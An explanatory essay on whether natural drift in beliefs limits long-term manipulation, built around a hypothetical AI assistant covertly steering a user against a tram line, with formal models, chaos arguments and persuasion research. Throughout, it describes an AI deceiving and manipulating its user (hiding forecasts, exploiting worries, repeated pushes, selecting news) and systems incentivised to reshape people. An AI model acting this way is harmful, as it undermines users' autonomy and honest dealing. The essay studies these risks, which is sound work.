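# Whether Drift in People's Beliefs Prevents Long-Term Manipulation

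## What sustained manipulation is and how drift could stop it

Sustained manipulation means keeping a person's beliefs or behaviour on a chosen course over weeks, months or years, by means that bypass or exploit the person's judgement. Political movements, cults and abusive partners have all tried it, and now that many people talk to AI systems every day, researchers ask whether such a system could do it too. One reason for doubt is that people's beliefs, moods and habits keep changing for reasons unrelated to the manipulator. This change, called drift, may undo whatever the manipulator achieved.

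Suppose an AI assistant is trying to get one of its users, Anna, to oppose a new tram line when her city votes on it in a year. Today she is mildly in favour. The assistant talks with her most days. During the year, Anna also reads the local news, argues with friends, and in the fifth month changes jobs and starts crossing the city every morning. By the day of the vote, the assistant is one influence among hundreds. Whether it can still determine what she thinks depends on how the other influences affect her, and on whether it can detect those effects and respond.

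There is little evidence on cases like Anna's, in which someone uses one assistant for a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that in experiments AI systems often change people's views at least as well as non-expert humans do. It also cites research in which people who use AI for longer, and in more personal ways, are more likely to find its output persuasive. The report finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective outside the laboratory, and it calls for more research on how long the effects last under realistic conditions.

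### Manipulation and persuasion

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the main accounts into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Another popular account, that manipulation is hidden influence, fits deception well but not guilt trips or nagging, which people commonly call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Defined broadly enough to cover all of these, manipulation is changing what someone believes, wants or does by means that bypass or exploit their judgement.

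The same entry distinguishes everyday tactics from the "global" manipulation of the free-will literature, where someone reprograms most of a victim's mind by brain engineering, brainwashing or supernatural means. Philosophers stipulate that manipulation succeeds in these thought experiments, but the claim that everyday tactics can succeed over a year needs evidence.

Persuasion means changing someone's mind with messages of any kind, honest or not. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) treat manipulation as the part of persuasion that subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons for the other person to weigh. If the assistant shows Anna the real construction costs, it persuades her rationally. If it hides the passenger forecasts and plays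 on her worries about her street, it manipulates her. Both could leave her with the same opinion on the day of the vote, and a survey of her opinion would not show which had happened. Most experiments have this limitation. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it records that people changed their minds or behaviour, whether or not they were manipulated.

### The person as a changing state

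The remaining terms describe a person over time. Anna's state is her beliefs, preferences, mood and habits at a given moment, taken together as a quantity that can change. Researchers who study how AI systems might tamper with the beliefs of the people who train them write the change as a probability:

$$P(\theta^*_{t+1} \mid \theta^*_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $t$ counts time steps, say weeks. The agent's action $a_t$ is what the assistant writes to Anna this week. The environment $s_t$ is everything around her, including newspapers, friends, her job and the weather. $\theta^*_t$ (theta) is Anna's state this week, and the star marks her actual state as opposed to the assistant's estimate of it. $\theta^*_{t+1}$ is her state next week. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression gives the probability of each state Anna might be in next week, given her present state, her surroundings and the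 assistant's action. We use probabilities because the same message in the same circumstances will not always have the same effect.

Drift comes mainly from the environment, $s_t$. Anna's own state adds a little, as when a bad mood passes, and so does chance. But the agent can also act on the environment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a fuller version, $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, in which the environment and the person change together. If an assistant also picks Anna's news, it is changing $s$, and the effect of that news on her no longer counts as drift.

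Distinguishing drift from influence requires a baseline, which is the state Anna would be in, or return to, without the manipulator. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define the baseline as what would happen if the system did nothing at every step. The system has influenced a person if the probabilities of her possible paths differ from what they would be under that inaction. Anna's initial opinion can't be the baseline because people also change without being manipulated, and many of those changes are for the better, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). For example, Anna might turn against the tram because she read the city budget, not because of anything the assistant did.

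Nobody can observe the same Anna with and without the assistant, so every practical baseline is an approximation. Experimenters use a control group. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a feed that shows items at random as a baseline for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on a video site or news feed. In the paper's simulation, users with the random feed drifted towards one end of a scale of tastes, but a recommender trained for long-run engagement overcame that drift and moved them to the other end. The simulated users followed a mathematical model of preference change, and real people may resist such influence more or less than they did.

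The horizon is the time between an act of influence and its intended result. A conversation in the first week has a horizon of a year, while one on the eve of the vote has a horizon of a day. An agent with a year-long aim therefore doesn't have to rely on what it did a year earlier. A one-off push is a single act of influence with no follow-up. Retention is the share of the change caused by an act that remains after a given time. Feedback means observing the person's current state and adjusting the next act to it.

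Feedback is limited by how accurately a person's state can be observed, and no one can observe it directly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models preferences and beliefs as separate hidden quantities that a system has to infer from what the person says and does. Current models have trouble with such inferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on six months of simulated conversation in which life events changed what a user wanted without the user saying so. For example, one user liked Socratic discussion but preferred direct answers after becoming a chief executive. When the models erred, all 25 picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options.

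Newer models also had this problem. On 200 of the questions, with only the relevant conversations to read, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 27% right and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 58%. These raw scores exaggerate the weakness, because the test keeps only questions that five other models had failed without the history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. The gains suggest that much of the difficulty disappears when users talk openly about what has changed, as many people do with an assistant.

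### Four kinds of drift

How much of the assistant's influence on Anna lasts depends on how she drifts. She may return to a baseline: after a persuasive conversation, she cools on the tram for a week, then goes back to mild support because she forgets the arguments but keeps her old reasons for liking trams. Some parts of a person's state return faster than others. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, hunger and arousal alter what people want in the moment, while abstract values persist over long periods. When the baseline is strong, the effect of a single attempt at persuasion fades quickly. But because the return is regular, an agent could in principle maintain the effect by repeating the persuasion, though it would have to do so indefinitely.

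Random wandering has no such pull. A new commute, a friend's accident and a rise in the rent each move Anna's opinion a little, in no particular direction. An early push does not fade but stays in the total. After a year, though, so many other shocks have piled up that knowing about the push does little to help predict Anna's opinion. If a million people received the same push, it would still show in their average opinion. Random wandering is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a manipulator who needs to sway one particular person on one particular day than for one who needs a few extra points in a referendum.

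Li and colleagues also collected data from real people, which give some idea of the size of these shocks. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants named experiences they had planned, listed six preferences that each might affect, and rated those preferences before the event and again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. So an ordinary event can change several of a person's preferences substantially within two weeks, but more than four in five events produced no such shift, even though participants had picked preferences they thought might change. The study covered everyday matters such as food and work style, not political opinions, and two weeks is too short to show whether a change lasts or soon reverses.

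Over longer periods, drift has more causes. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes developmental and personality changes that can alter a person's higher-level goals over months. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in conditions. These broader changes can move whole populations in the same direction, so they do not average out across a million people like Anna, and only a comparison with people who had no assistant would reveal the assistant's influence.

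Other people may also push back on purpose. Suppose Anna's brother notices that she keeps repeating odd claims about the tram and talks them through with her. Unlike chance influences, deliberate counter-influence responds to the manipulation. The harder the assistant pushes, the more likely someone is to notice and reply, so in the notation above, later values of $s$ depend on earlier values of $a$. Some opponents, such as a pro-tram campaign, are fixed sources, meaning that they influence others without changing their own opinion, and they will still be there in month twelve. But people can reply deliberately to the assistant's influence only if they notice it. Carroll and colleagues (2023) list covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her, as one of four aspects that might define manipulation, and they note that people may fail to resist influence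 they are unaware of. The people around them may fail to counter it for the same reason.

The last kind, self-reinforcing change, can work in the manipulator's favour. If Anna signs a petition against the tram, she may come to dislike the tram more because she signed, join a residents' group, and then hear mostly from its members. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, chiefly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. They also cite findings on sunk costs that people persist in failing courses of action because of what they have already invested. Mild support for a tram line is the sort of weak preference that one would expect to change in this way. But the process favours whichever side moves first. If Anna's new commute had made her a keen tram user in month five, the same process would have strengthened her support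 until the assistant could no longer change her mind. Strictly, drift is only the change that would have happened without the assistant, so any change that follows from the assistant's push counts as its influence, even if Anna does the rest herself.

### Incentive and feasibility

Having a reason to manipulate people is different from being able to succeed at it over a year, though discussions of AI often conflate the two. An AI system has an incentive to influence people, as the 2023 paper uses the word, if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender may get more engagement from users whose behaviour is predictable, so making them predictable can raise its reward. But a system with such an incentive may lack the data or training to act on it, or may act on it and fail.

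Carroll and colleagues note that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them, because the attempt would not be worth the effort. If drift erased all influence within days, training would provide little reward for year-long schemes.

Formal work on incentives tends to assume that attempts to influence people succeed. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives an example in which a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure turns him into a believer, and one step without exposure turns him back. He rates an exposure at −100 in his normal state and +100 as a believer. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at each step will expose him every time if it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob's tendency to return to his baseline does not protect him, because the system never pauses and every exposure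 takes effect.

The paper also proves, more generally, that if a person yields a higher average reward after being changed, a system with a long enough planning horizon has an incentive to change her. The proof assumes that she cannot change back, which rules out the drift that might protect Anna. Results like these show what a system would have reason to do if its influence lasted or could be renewed at will.

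Experiments also find that more attempts at manipulation do not always change people more. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a policy, investment or health choice. In the policy studies, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative cues when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Across the studies, the two conditions often did not differ significantly in how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, but this does not establish that the appeals caused people to resist. The studies covered only single conversations, so they do not test drift.

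There are three main positions on whether manipulation can work over months and years. The first is that people are too unpredictable for anyone to steer them far ahead, since small unforeseen events will undo any plan. The second is that other people protect us, because friends, rivals and institutions supply competing views. Bengio and colleagues also list these competing views among the possible reasons why AI persuasion may work less well in the world than in the laboratory. The third position, which opposes both, is that a persistent manipulator can check what Anna believes each week and push again, so it does not need to predict her beliefs a year ahead.

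## The view that people are too unpredictable to steer for long

The claim that nobody can steer a person for long rests on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small differences grow exponentially. Two copies of a chaotic system that start almost identical soon have no more in common than two copies picked at random. If Anna is such a system, the assistant could know nearly everything about her today and still be unable to tell whether a remark this week will make her more or less likely to oppose the tram in a year. Greater intelligence would not solve the problem, because the assistant would still lack exact measurements. If the argument works, it therefore applies even to a manipulator far more capable than any existing AI system.

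### How errors grow in a game of pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculated how fast errors grow in a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between any two is at least 5 cm. The player wants the ball to bounce between the disks for as long as possible, so they need to know where it will go.

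Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance $\delta$. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets its surface at a slightly different angle, and the difference is at least $\delta/R$. The bounce doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least $2\delta/R$. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is at least $2L\delta/R$ away from where it should be. With these measurements, $2L/R$ is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. If the error starts at $\delta_0$, then after $N$ bounces it is

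$$\delta_N \geq \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N \delta_0 = 5^N \delta_0$$

If the first error is $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, the error after 12 bounces is 2.4 cm, because $5^{12}$ is about 244 million. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disk may miss it.

Better instruments help little. The error reaches 2 cm after $\log(2\text{ cm}/\delta_0)/\log 5$ bounces. That is 3.3 bounces for an instrument accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, 7.6 for one a thousand times better, and 11.9 after another thousandfold improvement, which brings the error down to the width of an atom. Each thousandfold improvement adds only about four bounces, a pattern that Heninger and Johnson (2023) call logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. At the scale of atoms, more precision stops helping, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle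 makes the ball's velocity less certain the more exactly its position is known. Meteorologists have proposed that some fluids are even harder to predict, with a forecasting limit that no reduction in the initial error can extend.

If the assistant's errors about Anna's state doubled every week, halving its initial error would give it only one extra week of foresight. Over a year, the error would grow by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion. Nobody has measured such a rate for opinions, and errors may grow much more slowly or not exponentially at all. But if opinions behaved like pinballs, a year-long forecast would be hopeless.

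However, chaotic systems can still be predicted for a while. Gilpin (2023) tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems and found that the best large machine-learning models made accurate predictions for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is the time an error takes to grow by a fixed factor, usually about 2.7, so an error grows by a factor of about 26 billion over two dozen of them. But these systems had few variables. A person has vastly more, and an assistant can't observe most of them.

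### From pinballs to brains

There is good evidence of chaos in parts of the nervous system. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments in which researchers flashed a light at a retina. Below nine flashes a second, the neurons respond to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the pattern repeats every two flashes, and above twelve, every four. Above fifteen, it becomes chaotic, and people report that the light flickers. During an epileptic seizure, whole-brain activity is clearly chaotic, and errors in predicting it double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The evidence is less clear for normal brain activity, because researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise.

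AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to "hacking humans", the worry that a superintelligent system could make a working copy of someone's brain and rehearse manipulation on it. The system would try thousands of openings on a copy of Anna, see which one turned the copy against the tram, and then use that one on Anna. AI Impacts argues that wherever brain activity is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. Forecasts as good as the best in Gilpin's tests would extend that to less than half a minute. After that, the copy's answers would no longer show how Anna would respond. For the same reason, AI Impacts thinks it less likely that someone could design an image or a text to trigger one precise response in a particular person.

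The weak point in this argument is the step from neurons to opinions. Anna's neurons may become unpredictable within a second, yet she has liked trams for years. AI Impacts itself calls the strong claim, that nobody can predict people far ahead, "clearly false", and gives several reasons why behaviour can be predictable even if the brain is chaotic. The parts of the brain that matter for some behaviour may not be chaotic. Where they are, the chaos may still have stable averages. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. An assistant that cannot predict what Anna will say next March may still be able to predict how people with her commute and politics tend to vote. It could then test its messages on a statistical model of such people instead of a copy of her.

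AI Impacts doesn't claim that statistical prediction of people will always work. A brain may switch unpredictably between several patterns of activity, or its average activity may drift chaotically. Either would make past behaviour a poor predictor of future behaviour, and the group leaves open how often this happens. It also acknowledges that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day. The same principle underlies the view that a persistent manipulator can correct for drift.

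People predict each other by putting themselves in the other's place, and AI Impacts suggests that this may work because their brains are built alike. If so, an AI system built very differently might do worse, which would give human manipulators an advantage. But the *International AI Safety Report* found that AI systems often change people's views at least as well as non-expert humans do, so a similar brain does not seem necessary for persuading someone in a single conversation. It is unknown whether a similar brain matters for manipulating someone over a year.

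### Whether intelligence helps less over longer horizons

A manipulator might not need exact predictions if it were much better at strategy than the people around Anna. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that this advantage shrinks the further ahead the manipulator plans. In the short run, a sophisticated forecaster beats a simple one by a wide margin. Over longer periods everyone's errors grow, until even the most intelligent forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer, whose work others can check when it is finished, than as a chief executive, whose strategy may take years to test.

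As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army, matched with the men's later professions. The table gives scores in standard deviations (SD) above the average. The first five rows are the jobs that Barak and Edelman think require decisions over longer periods or about more people.

| Profession | Cognitive score (SD above average) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
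|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |

The leaders earn more than the professionals but score lower, which Barak and Edelman take as a sign that long-horizon work depends less on processing information quickly. This is weak evidence. Employers and voters also select for other traits, such as charm or ambition, which lowers the average score of the people they choose even if intelligence helps at every level. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.85, although the heads of the largest firms have the longest horizons by Barak and Edelman's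 own criterion. We also can't infer much about a system far outside the human range from data on people with scores up to about one standard deviation above average.

AI Impacts accepts part of the argument but suggests that the relevant horizon should depend on how chaotic a system is as well as on time, since a year is short for a glacier and long for a stock market. It also disputes that long-horizon tasks need less skill, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult. It argues instead that each extra bit of intelligence helps less on these tasks. This would also explain the Swedish scores if leaders must trade some intelligence for charisma. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligent system's advantage may be smaller than many people expect, but that the argument gives no reason to think it is close to zero.

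Other critics deny that chaos theory fits the case. In a chaotic system that stays within a fixed range, such as the weather, information about the starting point eventually disappears. But wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods, and a planner can build on such trends. One reply is that the future has a predictable part, such as a steady trend, which a simple rule can forecast, and a chaotic part, which is noise that nobody can forecast. On this view, noise disrupts complicated rules more easily, so simple rules should do better in the long run. The critics respond that the world contains processes that run at many different speeds and affect each other, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do now.

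Whether Anna's opinion of the tram can be predicted depends on which parts of her life determine it. Her mood changes by the hour, but her friendships and her trust in the city council may last for years. If her opinion depends mainly on things that change slowly, it is fairly predictable, and a simple plan could affect it. Barak and Edelman might still be right that a brilliant manipulator would do little better than an ordinary one. That would somewhat reassure people who fear superhuman strategy, but it would not protect Anna from ordinary manipulators, who sometimes succeed.

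Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation in particular. They write that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how little an intelligence advantage helps. The example supports them less than it seems to, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something better, and so will get the bone more often than another dog would.

Barak has not clearly withdrawn or renewed the argument since. Barak now works on AI alignment and safety at OpenAI as well as teaching at Harvard, and no post title on Barak's blog up to October 2026 refers back to the 2022 essay. Barak's *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses the image of AI as a benevolent dictator, but is more about who should rule than how far ahead anyone can plan. Early in 2026 Barak wrote that AI capabilities were still improving exponentially, most visibly in a graph by the evaluator METR,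 which shows the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people. The graph does not necessarily refute the claim about horizons, because a programmer, human or AI, can run tests throughout a long task and fix mistakes on the way, while Barak and Edelman were mainly concerned with strategies whose merits show only at the end.

### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

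Some sceptics reach a similar conclusion without chaos theory. They argue that every skill has a ceiling, a level above which further talent makes no difference. The ceiling is very low in noughts and crosses, where any attentive child can force a draw, and very high in chess, where a small group of players can beat everyone else. Skills with high ceilings, the sceptics argue, tend to belong to fields with clear rules and little noise. Persuasion is noisy and lacks clear rules, and its targets adapt and resist, so they expect its ceiling to be low.

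Supporters of this view cite several observations. Famous politicians mostly rose to power only once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and few have done so again in a different political system. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. Once salespeople reach a fairly modest level of skill, their success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Even the best political forecasters beat others only over limited periods into the future.

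These observations are suggestive, but some have other explanations. Politicians who win power usually stay in one country, so they may lack opportunities to repeat their success elsewhere. Lyndon Johnson, whose biographer Robert Caro describes him as a master of persuasion, is a possible counterexample. And if salespeople's success depends on the number of attempts they make, an AI manipulator that talks to millions of people every day may have an advantage over any salesperson, even if it is no more skilled in any one conversation.

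A more direct reply is that the low ceiling applies more to crowds than to individuals. A campaign that sends one message to a whole city can use only what its residents have in common, and a few facts, such as age, income and party, may capture most of that. Once the campaign knows these facts, more sophisticated methods add little. A private conversation can draw on much more. Anna has told the assistant about her street, her brother and her new job, and like most people she has preferences that don't fit together perfectly. A politician has to say the same thing to Anna and her neighbour, but the assistant could stress one preference to her and a different one to her neighbour.

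This reply is plausible, but it shows only that a private conversation offers more to exploit, not how much an AI system can gain from exploiting it. Akbulut and colleagues found that instructing a model to use manipulative tactics often made no significant difference to how much people changed. A low ceiling on how much people can be manipulated would explain this result, but so would a model that is bad at manipulation. AI Impacts suggested looking for a ceiling by examining the most effective brainwashing humans have achieved, but had not done so when it published the argument in 2023. It thought a fairly low ceiling was plausible, though it allowed that a superintelligent system might do better than people.

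A crowd is still more predictable than an individual, because random shocks to its members largely average out. A manipulator can therefore expect small, fairly predictable effects from addressing a crowd, and possibly larger but less predictable effects from talking to one person.

### Which plans the argument rules out

Chaos is most damaging to plans in which a manipulator acts once and then relies on a long chain of events it cannot observe. AI Impacts begins with an extreme example, in which an AI system confined to a box says something to its keeper. He then speaks in a slightly different tone to the next person he meets, which starts a chain of events ending with factories building weapons against humanity. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous because a chaotic process somewhere in the chain will make the outcome unpredictable. It also concedes that few people who worry about AI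 rely on such stories, and that it knew the example only from conversation.

In a version for Anna, a remark in the first week would lead her to mention the tram to a friend, who would invite her to a meeting, where she would meet someone who finally changes her mind eleven months later. Such a plan would probably fail even without chaos, so nobody, however intelligent, could rely on it. If it had twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of going as intended if the earlier ones had, it would succeed about 12% of the time. Chaos makes it worse, because the assistant could not even work out the chances of the later steps.

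The argument has much less force against plans that need only a rough forecast. If the assistant wants Anna to hear more criticism of the tram than praise over the year, it does not need to know what she will be doing on a particular Tuesday in May. Nor does it need a copy of her brain if it can ask her each week what she thinks. A manipulator that keeps watching and correcting can sometimes control what it cannot predict. Heninger and Johnson claim only that unpredictability makes it harder for a superintelligent system to gain "precise, long-term control" over a person, and someone trying to win a vote may not need precise or complete control. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* rejects the broader inference that chaos would make such a system weak.

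## The view that other people undo a manipulator's work

Anna's brother, the pro-tram campaign and the local newspaper have aims of their own, unlike a new job or a rise in the rent. So someone who doubts that chaos protects people can still doubt that sustained manipulation works. The assistant might predict Anna quite well and still fail, because somebody else would tell her the opposite of whatever it said.

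### Competing messages

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller gave an influential account of how competing messages form opinions. His model, called receive-accept-sample, has four axioms. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short teaching summary, covers the first three. People who engage more with an issue receive and understand more messages about it. People tend to resist messages that clash with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to see the clash. What they have thought about recently comes to mind more easily. The fourth axiom, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.

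On this account, Anna has a collection of considerations for and against the tram rather than a single stored opinion, and her answer depends on which ones she recalls. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, had already proposed a version in which citizens hear two opposing streams of messages at once. To use invented numbers, suppose the assistant gives Anna five arguments against the tram each week, and she takes in all five but accepts only one. Her friends and the newspaper offer four arguments in favour, and she takes in two and accepts one. Her new considerations are then evenly balanced. If the assistant doubles its output and she still accepts one in five of its arguments, two out of every three new considerations will be against the tram. The other side can restore the balance only by doubling its output too.

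Zaller's model also implies that campaigns have most influence on people who pay a moderate amount of attention to politics. People who follow politics closely receive many messages but can recognise the ones that clash with their views. People who ignore politics would accept almost anything, but few messages reach them. If someone receives a share $a$ of all messages and accepts a share $1-a$ of those, they accept $a(1-a)$ of all messages, which is 0.09 when $a$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.25 when $a$ is 0.5. But a daily conversation with an assistant removes the protection that inattentive people get from not listening. Someone who never reads about trams still reads what their assistant writes to them, and they may know too little to see where it conflicts with their values.

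Two decades later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller judged that the model was still sound but that the book had exaggerated the importance of what it explained, the positions people state in surveys after hearing from political elites. He thought it had understated the importance of opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that people may not be able to put into words. If Anna has a deep attachment to her neighbourhood, for instance, the assistant may change how she answers a question about the tram without changing much else. That might be enough, because when she votes she is also answering a question on one particular day.

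In experiments from 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how competing messages affected adults' and students' opinions about limits on urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Participants read different combinations of frames, which are arguments that stress one aspect of an issue. For the rally, free speech and public safety were strong frames, while temporary traffic disruption would be a weak one. When people read the strongest frame from each side together, the two tended to cancel, leaving opinions about where they would have been with no frames. A frame's strength mattered more than how often participants read it, so competition protected people best when the other side had a good argument.

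The results changed when Chong and Druckman presented the competing frames days or weeks apart, in experiments published in 2010 on the Patriot Act (an American anti-terrorism law) and on urban growth. Most participants gave more weight to the latest frame because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first frame formed a stable opinion and gave that frame more weight.

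The timing of opposing arguments matters a great deal in a year-long campaign. If Anna hears both sides in one evening, they may cancel out. If her brother visits in March and the vote is in June, most of his influence may have faded by then, while the assistant can talk to her on the morning of the vote. A daily newspaper doesn't have this problem. So the opposition has to be about as persistent as the manipulator, unless Anna is someone who thinks a question through once and keeps her answer.

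### Rival senders and a rational listener

Economists have a more exact version of the argument. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, model a sender who wants a certain decision and a receiver who makes it. The receiver is a rational Bayesian, which means that she revises her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require. She also knows how the sender chose what evidence to gather. Under these conditions, her expected belief after a message equals her belief before it:

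$$\sum_s P(s)\,\mu_s = \mu_0$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the probability she first gives to some claim, $P(s)$ is the chance that she gets message $s$, and $\mu_s$ is the probability she gives after that message. If she expected the messages to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a defendant is either guilty or innocent. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case and can choose what to investigate, but must by law report the result honestly. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation is perfect.

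The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It therefore points to guilt with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, since $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$, which is just enough for the judge to convict. In the other 40% of cases she knows that the defendant is innocent. Her expected belief is still $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$, but she convicts twice as often as she would if she knew who was guilty, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

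The prosecutor can therefore change the judge's decisions even though the formula keeps her average belief fixed. But the formula also limits how often this can work. However many tests the prosecutor runs, the judge's probability of guilt can end at 0.5 or higher in at most 60% of cases, because 60% of 0.5 already equals her average of 0.3. A year of honest messages to a listener who follows the formula therefore achieves no more than one well-designed message.

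The result changes if a defence lawyer can also commission any test. If the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and is about to convict, the lawyer gains from a conclusive test, because it will free the half of such defendants who are innocent. If she puts it at 0.4 and is about to acquit, the prosecutor gains from the same test, because it will convict the 40% who are guilty. Whenever the judge is unsure, one side gains from more evidence, so the only stable result is that she learns the truth, and the conviction rate falls back to 30%. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, show more generally that greater competition tends to increase the information that senders reveal, provided that each can choose any kind of evidence, including evidence that depends on what the others find. The senders' interests also matter, since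 two prosecutors could both be content with the imperfect test, just as two assistants that both opposed the tram could leave Anna no better informed than one.

Other work supports the main result. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models senders who compete for a receiver's business, and finds that each discloses more as rivals join, with full disclosure in the limit of infinitely many senders. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), single senders used noisy evidence, as the theory predicts, and receivers followed their suggestions. Two competing senders, who took turns in public, together revealed more than a single sender did.

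*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies this theory to rival AI providers, and *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends it to personalised conversations. In the model, competition stops providers from using private conversations to manipulate users, even though nobody else can see what each user is told, because providers have to reveal everything to win the user.

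Several assumptions behind these results fail for people like Anna. Tadepalli (2022) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, whether the theory could help people learn safely from persuasive AI. One reply was that an AI might get its listener to do something other than Bayesian updating. Another was that the theory assumes the sender is honest, although getting an AI to tell the truth is the harder problem, and that it requires listing every possible state of the world in advance, which is rarely practical.

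The honesty assumption is the most important of these, because manipulation often involves deception. Suppose the prosecutor secretly reports guilt in every case while the judge still trusts the original test. She will convict everyone, and her average belief will rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The limit on persistence also disappears, since each new lie can raise her belief further. A defence lawyer could still expose the lies, but only if the judge listened to both sides. Anna may use only one assistant and have no idea what its goals are. Competing newspapers can fail in the same way. When readers disagree sharply, each paper may do best by telling its own readers what they already think. Anyone who read all the papers could work out a balanced view, but few people read them all.

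### Pressure that provokes resistance

The opposition described so far existed from the start, but opposition may also grow in response to the manipulator. In an informal experiment in 2025, a newsletter writer opened a question on a prediction market, a website where people bet on future events, in this case with play money. The writer promised to try hard to settle the question as "no" unless other users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes". A couple of hundred people placed bets. They tried bad ratings, flattery, pictures of cats and pledges to charity, and one threatened to cut off his own toes. The writer concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that the "no" side made more effort as the "yes" side pushed harder, much as a heating system works harder when a room gets colder.

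A simple equation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the assistant's push would move Anna by $u$ if nobody replied, and that her friends push back with a force $k$ times the distance $x$ that she has actually moved. She then settles where

$$x = u - kx, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{u}{1+k}$$

If her friends push back by as much as her view has shifted ($k = 1$), half the effect remains. Even at $k = 4$, a fifth remains, because her friends worry less and ease off as she returns to her old view. To cancel the manipulator's push completely, they would have to keep increasing their efforts until she was all the way back, which is unusual among friends.

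The experiment is weak support for the thermostat, because the "yes" side won, an outcome to which the writer had at first given a chance of about 20%. In the last hours of the month, several users pledged large donations. The total came to about $4,000, of which the writer thought half might have gone to charity anyway. A running joke between one user and his son also helped. Critics replied that someone else might not have given in, and that the outcome therefore showed more about one person's price than about persuasion. The setting also favoured resistance, since every opponent could read the public comments, had a stake in the result and knew the deadline, while Anna's friends would have none of these advantages.

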